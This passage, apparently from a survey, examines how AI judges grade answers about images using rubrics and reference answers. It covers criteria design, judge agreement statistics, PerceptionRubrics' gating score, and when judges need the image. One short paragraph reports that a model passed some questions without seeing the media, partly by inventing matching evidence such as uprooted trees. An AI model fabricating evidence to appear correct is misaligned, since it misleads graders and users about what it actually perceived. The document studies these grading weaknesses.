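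- The answer must actually state what the criterion requires. Hedges and near misses get no credit, but the wording can differ.
- An answer that also states a contradictory alternative fails the criterion.
- Extra correct detail makes no difference. Extra false detail matters only if it contradicts a criterion.
- If the answer and the reference disagree, the reference is right.

An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. There are 723 criteria, and 71.5% of the questions have just one. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for people.

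### A chart question with a three-point rubric

Here is an invented example. A line chart shows monthly visitors to a museum and a zoo, with a small note saying that most of the museum's galleries closed for repairs in July. The question is when the zoo overtook the museum, and why. The rubric has three criteria:

1. The zoo overtook the museum in July.
2. The museum's visitors fell from 40,000 to 10,000.
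3. The zoo's visitors stayed at about 20,000.

| Answer | Criteria met | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In July. The museum fell from 40,000 visitors to 10,000, while the zoo stayed at 20,000." | 1, 2, 3 | Pass | Yes |
| "In July, when a strong summer season lifted the zoo from 20,000 visitors to 45,000, while the museum held steady at 40,000." | 1 | Fail | Yes |
| "In July, because most of the museum's galleries closed for repairs." | 1 | Fail | No |

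The second answer is fluent and consistent, so a judge that neglected the chart might accept it. With the rubric, the judge only has to notice that the numbers differ. The third answer is correct, but it relies on the note, which the rubric omits. Partial credit wouldn't help, because the second and third answers would both get one point out of three.

A judge that must apply the criteria strictly would still reject the third answer even if it saw the chart. To accept the answer, it would need both the chart and instructions that allow other explanations the chart supports.

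An answer with a false detail can also pass. For example, the first answer would still pass if it added that a fire had closed the museum, because that contradicts none of the criteria.

Both problems occur in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. One question is why a woman takes objects from other workers. An AI agent answered that she was an inspector checking that the pieces were made correctly, which matches the reason in the reference answer. The answer failed because it didn't mention that she hands the pieces back.

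In the other direction, GPT-6 Astra passed 6.6% of the time without seeing any images or videos. Many of these passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. In one case, the question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel, and the model correctly guessed a flood. It also invented evidence, such as uprooted trees, that happened to match the reference.

### Judges that can grade what they can't answer

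Guo and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from five models to see whether the choice of judge mattered. All three judges had also taken the test, with the images and videos.

| Judge | Own pass rate on the test | Average pass rate it gave the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.7% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 31.9% | 37.9% |

The judges gave the same verdict on 95.2% of answers, with kappas of at least 0.91 between each pair, and ranked the five models in the same order. Yet each judge could correctly answer fewer than a third of the questions itself. A judge with a good reference can therefore grade consistently on questions it would usually get wrong. The judges also showed no clear sign of favouring models from their own company.

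However, all three judges used the same references, so a mistake in a reference would mislead them all. Guo and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, though people's 93.1% pass rate offers some indirect reassurance. If the same judge graded the people's answers, it wrongly rejected at most 6.9% of them, but it could also have wrongly accepted some.

Two other benchmarks provide direct comparisons with people:

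- For *VISTAQA* (2026), people checked 250 answers to questions about images. Qwen2.5-14B, which can't process images, had a kappa of 0.840 with them. The much newer GPT-5.4 reached 0.864.
- In *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a judge had a kappa of 0.937 with the majority verdict of three people on 200 answers about scientific diagrams. The people's kappa with each other was 0.915.

These results are much better than most agreement figures for judges that must interpret the image themselves. But deciding whether an answer is correct is easier than deciding which of two decent answers people will prefer. The human graders in *Diagram-MMU* also saw the reference answer, so an error in it could have misled both them and the judge.

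### PerceptionRubrics: essential facts as a gate

A short answer may need only one criterion, but a detailed description makes many claims of unequal importance. To grade such descriptions, *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides 10,718 criteria for 1,038 crowded images, including charts, documents and screenshots.

They produced the criteria in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 each describe the image, then compare and rewrite the descriptions for up to two rounds. The researchers discard the image if the models can't agree on the best description. Otherwise, people check and correct it. The final descriptions average 770 words.
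2. Gemini 3 Pro uses the image and this description to write "Must-Right" criteria for the essential facts, about four per image. For a photograph of a Tesla on a wet road, a description only has to mention a car, so it isn't penalised for leaving out the make.
3. Gemini 3 Pro also compares the description with other models' attempts and turns their mistakes into "Easy-Wrong" criteria, about six per image. One set of criteria for a chart, for example, requires the description to say that a certain curve is dotted and not dashed.

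The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, receives only the criteria and the description it is grading. If the description fails any Must-Right criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of Easy-Wrong criteria it meets:

$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

$G$ is 1 if the description meets every Must-Right criterion and 0 otherwise. $k$ is the number of Easy-Wrong criteria, and $e_i$ is 1 if the description meets Easy-Wrong criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise.

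Suppose an image has four Must-Right and six Easy-Wrong criteria. A description that meets all four Must-Right criteria and three of the Easy-Wrong ones scores 0.5. A description that fails one Must-Right criterion but meets the other nine criteria scores 0. A plain average over all ten criteria would rank the second description higher, at 0.9 to 0.7.

This rule produces much lower scores than grading each fact separately:

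| Model | Must-Right criteria met | Descriptions that met all of them | Expected if errors were independent | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 84.5% | 84% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 79.6% | 77% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.3% | 56.7% | 54% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 70.0% | 32.3% | 25% | 12.6% |

Multiplying the chances of meeting each criterion explains most of the gap between the first two columns of figures, which Wei and colleagues call a "reliability gap" and attribute to a systematic failure to get all the essential facts right together. The fourth column shows the share of criteria met raised to the power of 3.9, the average number of Must-Right criteria per image, and its figures are close to the actual results. The models did slightly better than these figures, so they don't seem to have any special difficulty with combinations of facts.

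The gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a description meets, a perfect description with four Must-Right criteria has an 11% chance of scoring zero.

As evidence that the scores match human preferences, Wei and colleagues compared them with ratings on Vision Arena, where people vote on models' answers about images. Across five models, the Pearson correlation was 0.916 and the rankings were identical. With so few models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.99. The gate wasn't necessary for the identical rankings, because the average Easy-Wrong scores ranked the models the same way without it. Like SciEx's exam totals, these scores are for whole models, so they are weak evidence of agreement on single answers.

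### The reference answer matters more than detailed criteria

Separate criteria may add little when a question has a definite answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured the judges' consistency by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from differences between judges or random error.

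| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing both also made the judges more generous, by 7.4% of full marks. The judges received any figures in all three conditions, so the figures didn't make up for losing the official answer. Losing that answer did little harm on questions the judges could solve themselves, such as one in maths. This suggests that references are most useful where judges read images poorly. No human marker scored the answers, so Lin's results measure the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

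### When the written text is incomplete or wrong

Incomplete references mainly cause judges to reject correct answers. In a test on text questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that a judge using references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrong rejections involved incomplete references. The same may have happened with SciEx's image-related questions.

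Rubrics for images are especially likely to be incomplete. *PerceptionRubrics* checks about ten points per image, while its image descriptions average 770 words. If a model describes an object that isn't in the image and none of the criteria mention it, the judge won't detect the error.

The text can also be wrong. In *PerceptionRubrics*, AI models draft the descriptions, so their visual errors can end up in the criteria unless someone catches them. Human checkers found that one draft described the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork. A mistake like this affects every model's grade, whereas a judge that looks at the image can make different mistakes on different answers.

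Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers to text questions with different ones and found that even strong judges often failed to grade by the replacements. They were particularly unreliable when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge might therefore reject a correct reference if the picture is unusual. For example, a judge that can't see the three-legged bird in Vo and colleagues' counting experiments has only the reference as evidence that "three" is right.

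Questions with several good answers are even harder to grade this way because the reference or rubric has to cover all of them, and the rubrics used by Patel and colleagues sometimes didn't. Guo and colleagues removed questions without one agreed answer, so the high agreement between their judges doesn't show how well the method would work on such questions.

### Answers that are themselves images

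When the answer is a picture, the judge has to see it, although a rubric can still list what to look for. In *UEval* (2026), where answers combine text and images, the judge receives both and checks one criterion at a time. If a criterion requires an image to show an action, a caption inside the image that describes the action is usually not enough.

Written visual cues help a little. *KnowVis* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 480 generated images with notes on what they should show. Removing the visual cues reduced the model's agreement with people from 88.1% to 86.1%.

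Agreement can be much worse for other visual work. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office tasks, the scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave had a Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.790 on text outputs and −0.259 on visual ones. With only 24 outputs of each kind, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but the large gap between the two is unlikely to be.

### When the judge should have both

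A judge should see both the image and the written text when a good answer may rely on details that nobody wrote down. For example, Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing the Big Picture*, had models decide whether 150 drawings by American elementary school pupils answered maths problems correctly. The models first saw only the drawing, then the drawing with a teacher's description of it. The table gives the models' kappas with the teachers' final grades.

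| Judge | Drawing only | Drawing and description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Two teachers grading independently had a kappa of 0.45, so the descriptions brought the judges to about the level of human agreement. But the teachers who graded the drawings also wrote the descriptions, which may have conveyed how they interpreted unclear drawings. Henkel and colleagues didn't test the descriptions alone, so it isn't clear how much the drawings contributed.

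The judge also needs the image if it is meant to penalise invented visual details. *RuCL* (2026) gives its judge the image, the correct answer and the rubric, and asks for specific evidence for each verdict. *V-Rubrics* (2026) has separate criteria for visual facts, reasoning and following instructions, so a judge can penalise an invented object even if the final answer is right.

If the text already settles the question, adding an image can lower an AI judge's agreement with people. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), 13 judges labelled expressions whose meaning didn't depend on a picture. Adding a matching image changed many individual labels, but agreement with people fell only slightly, from 54.4% to 53.7%. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared the work of web-browsing agents. It agreed with people 79% of the time when it had only a text record of what the agents did, and 68%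 when it also had screen recordings. That test used only 25 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

For factual questions, a developer could combine the two approaches. A judge without the image would grade every answer first. Because a match with the reference is rarely wrong, only the rejected answers would go to a second judge. That judge would also have the image and could accept any answer the image supports. In the museum example, it could accept the answer about the closed galleries. This method wouldn't catch the invented fire, because the first judge would accept that answer.
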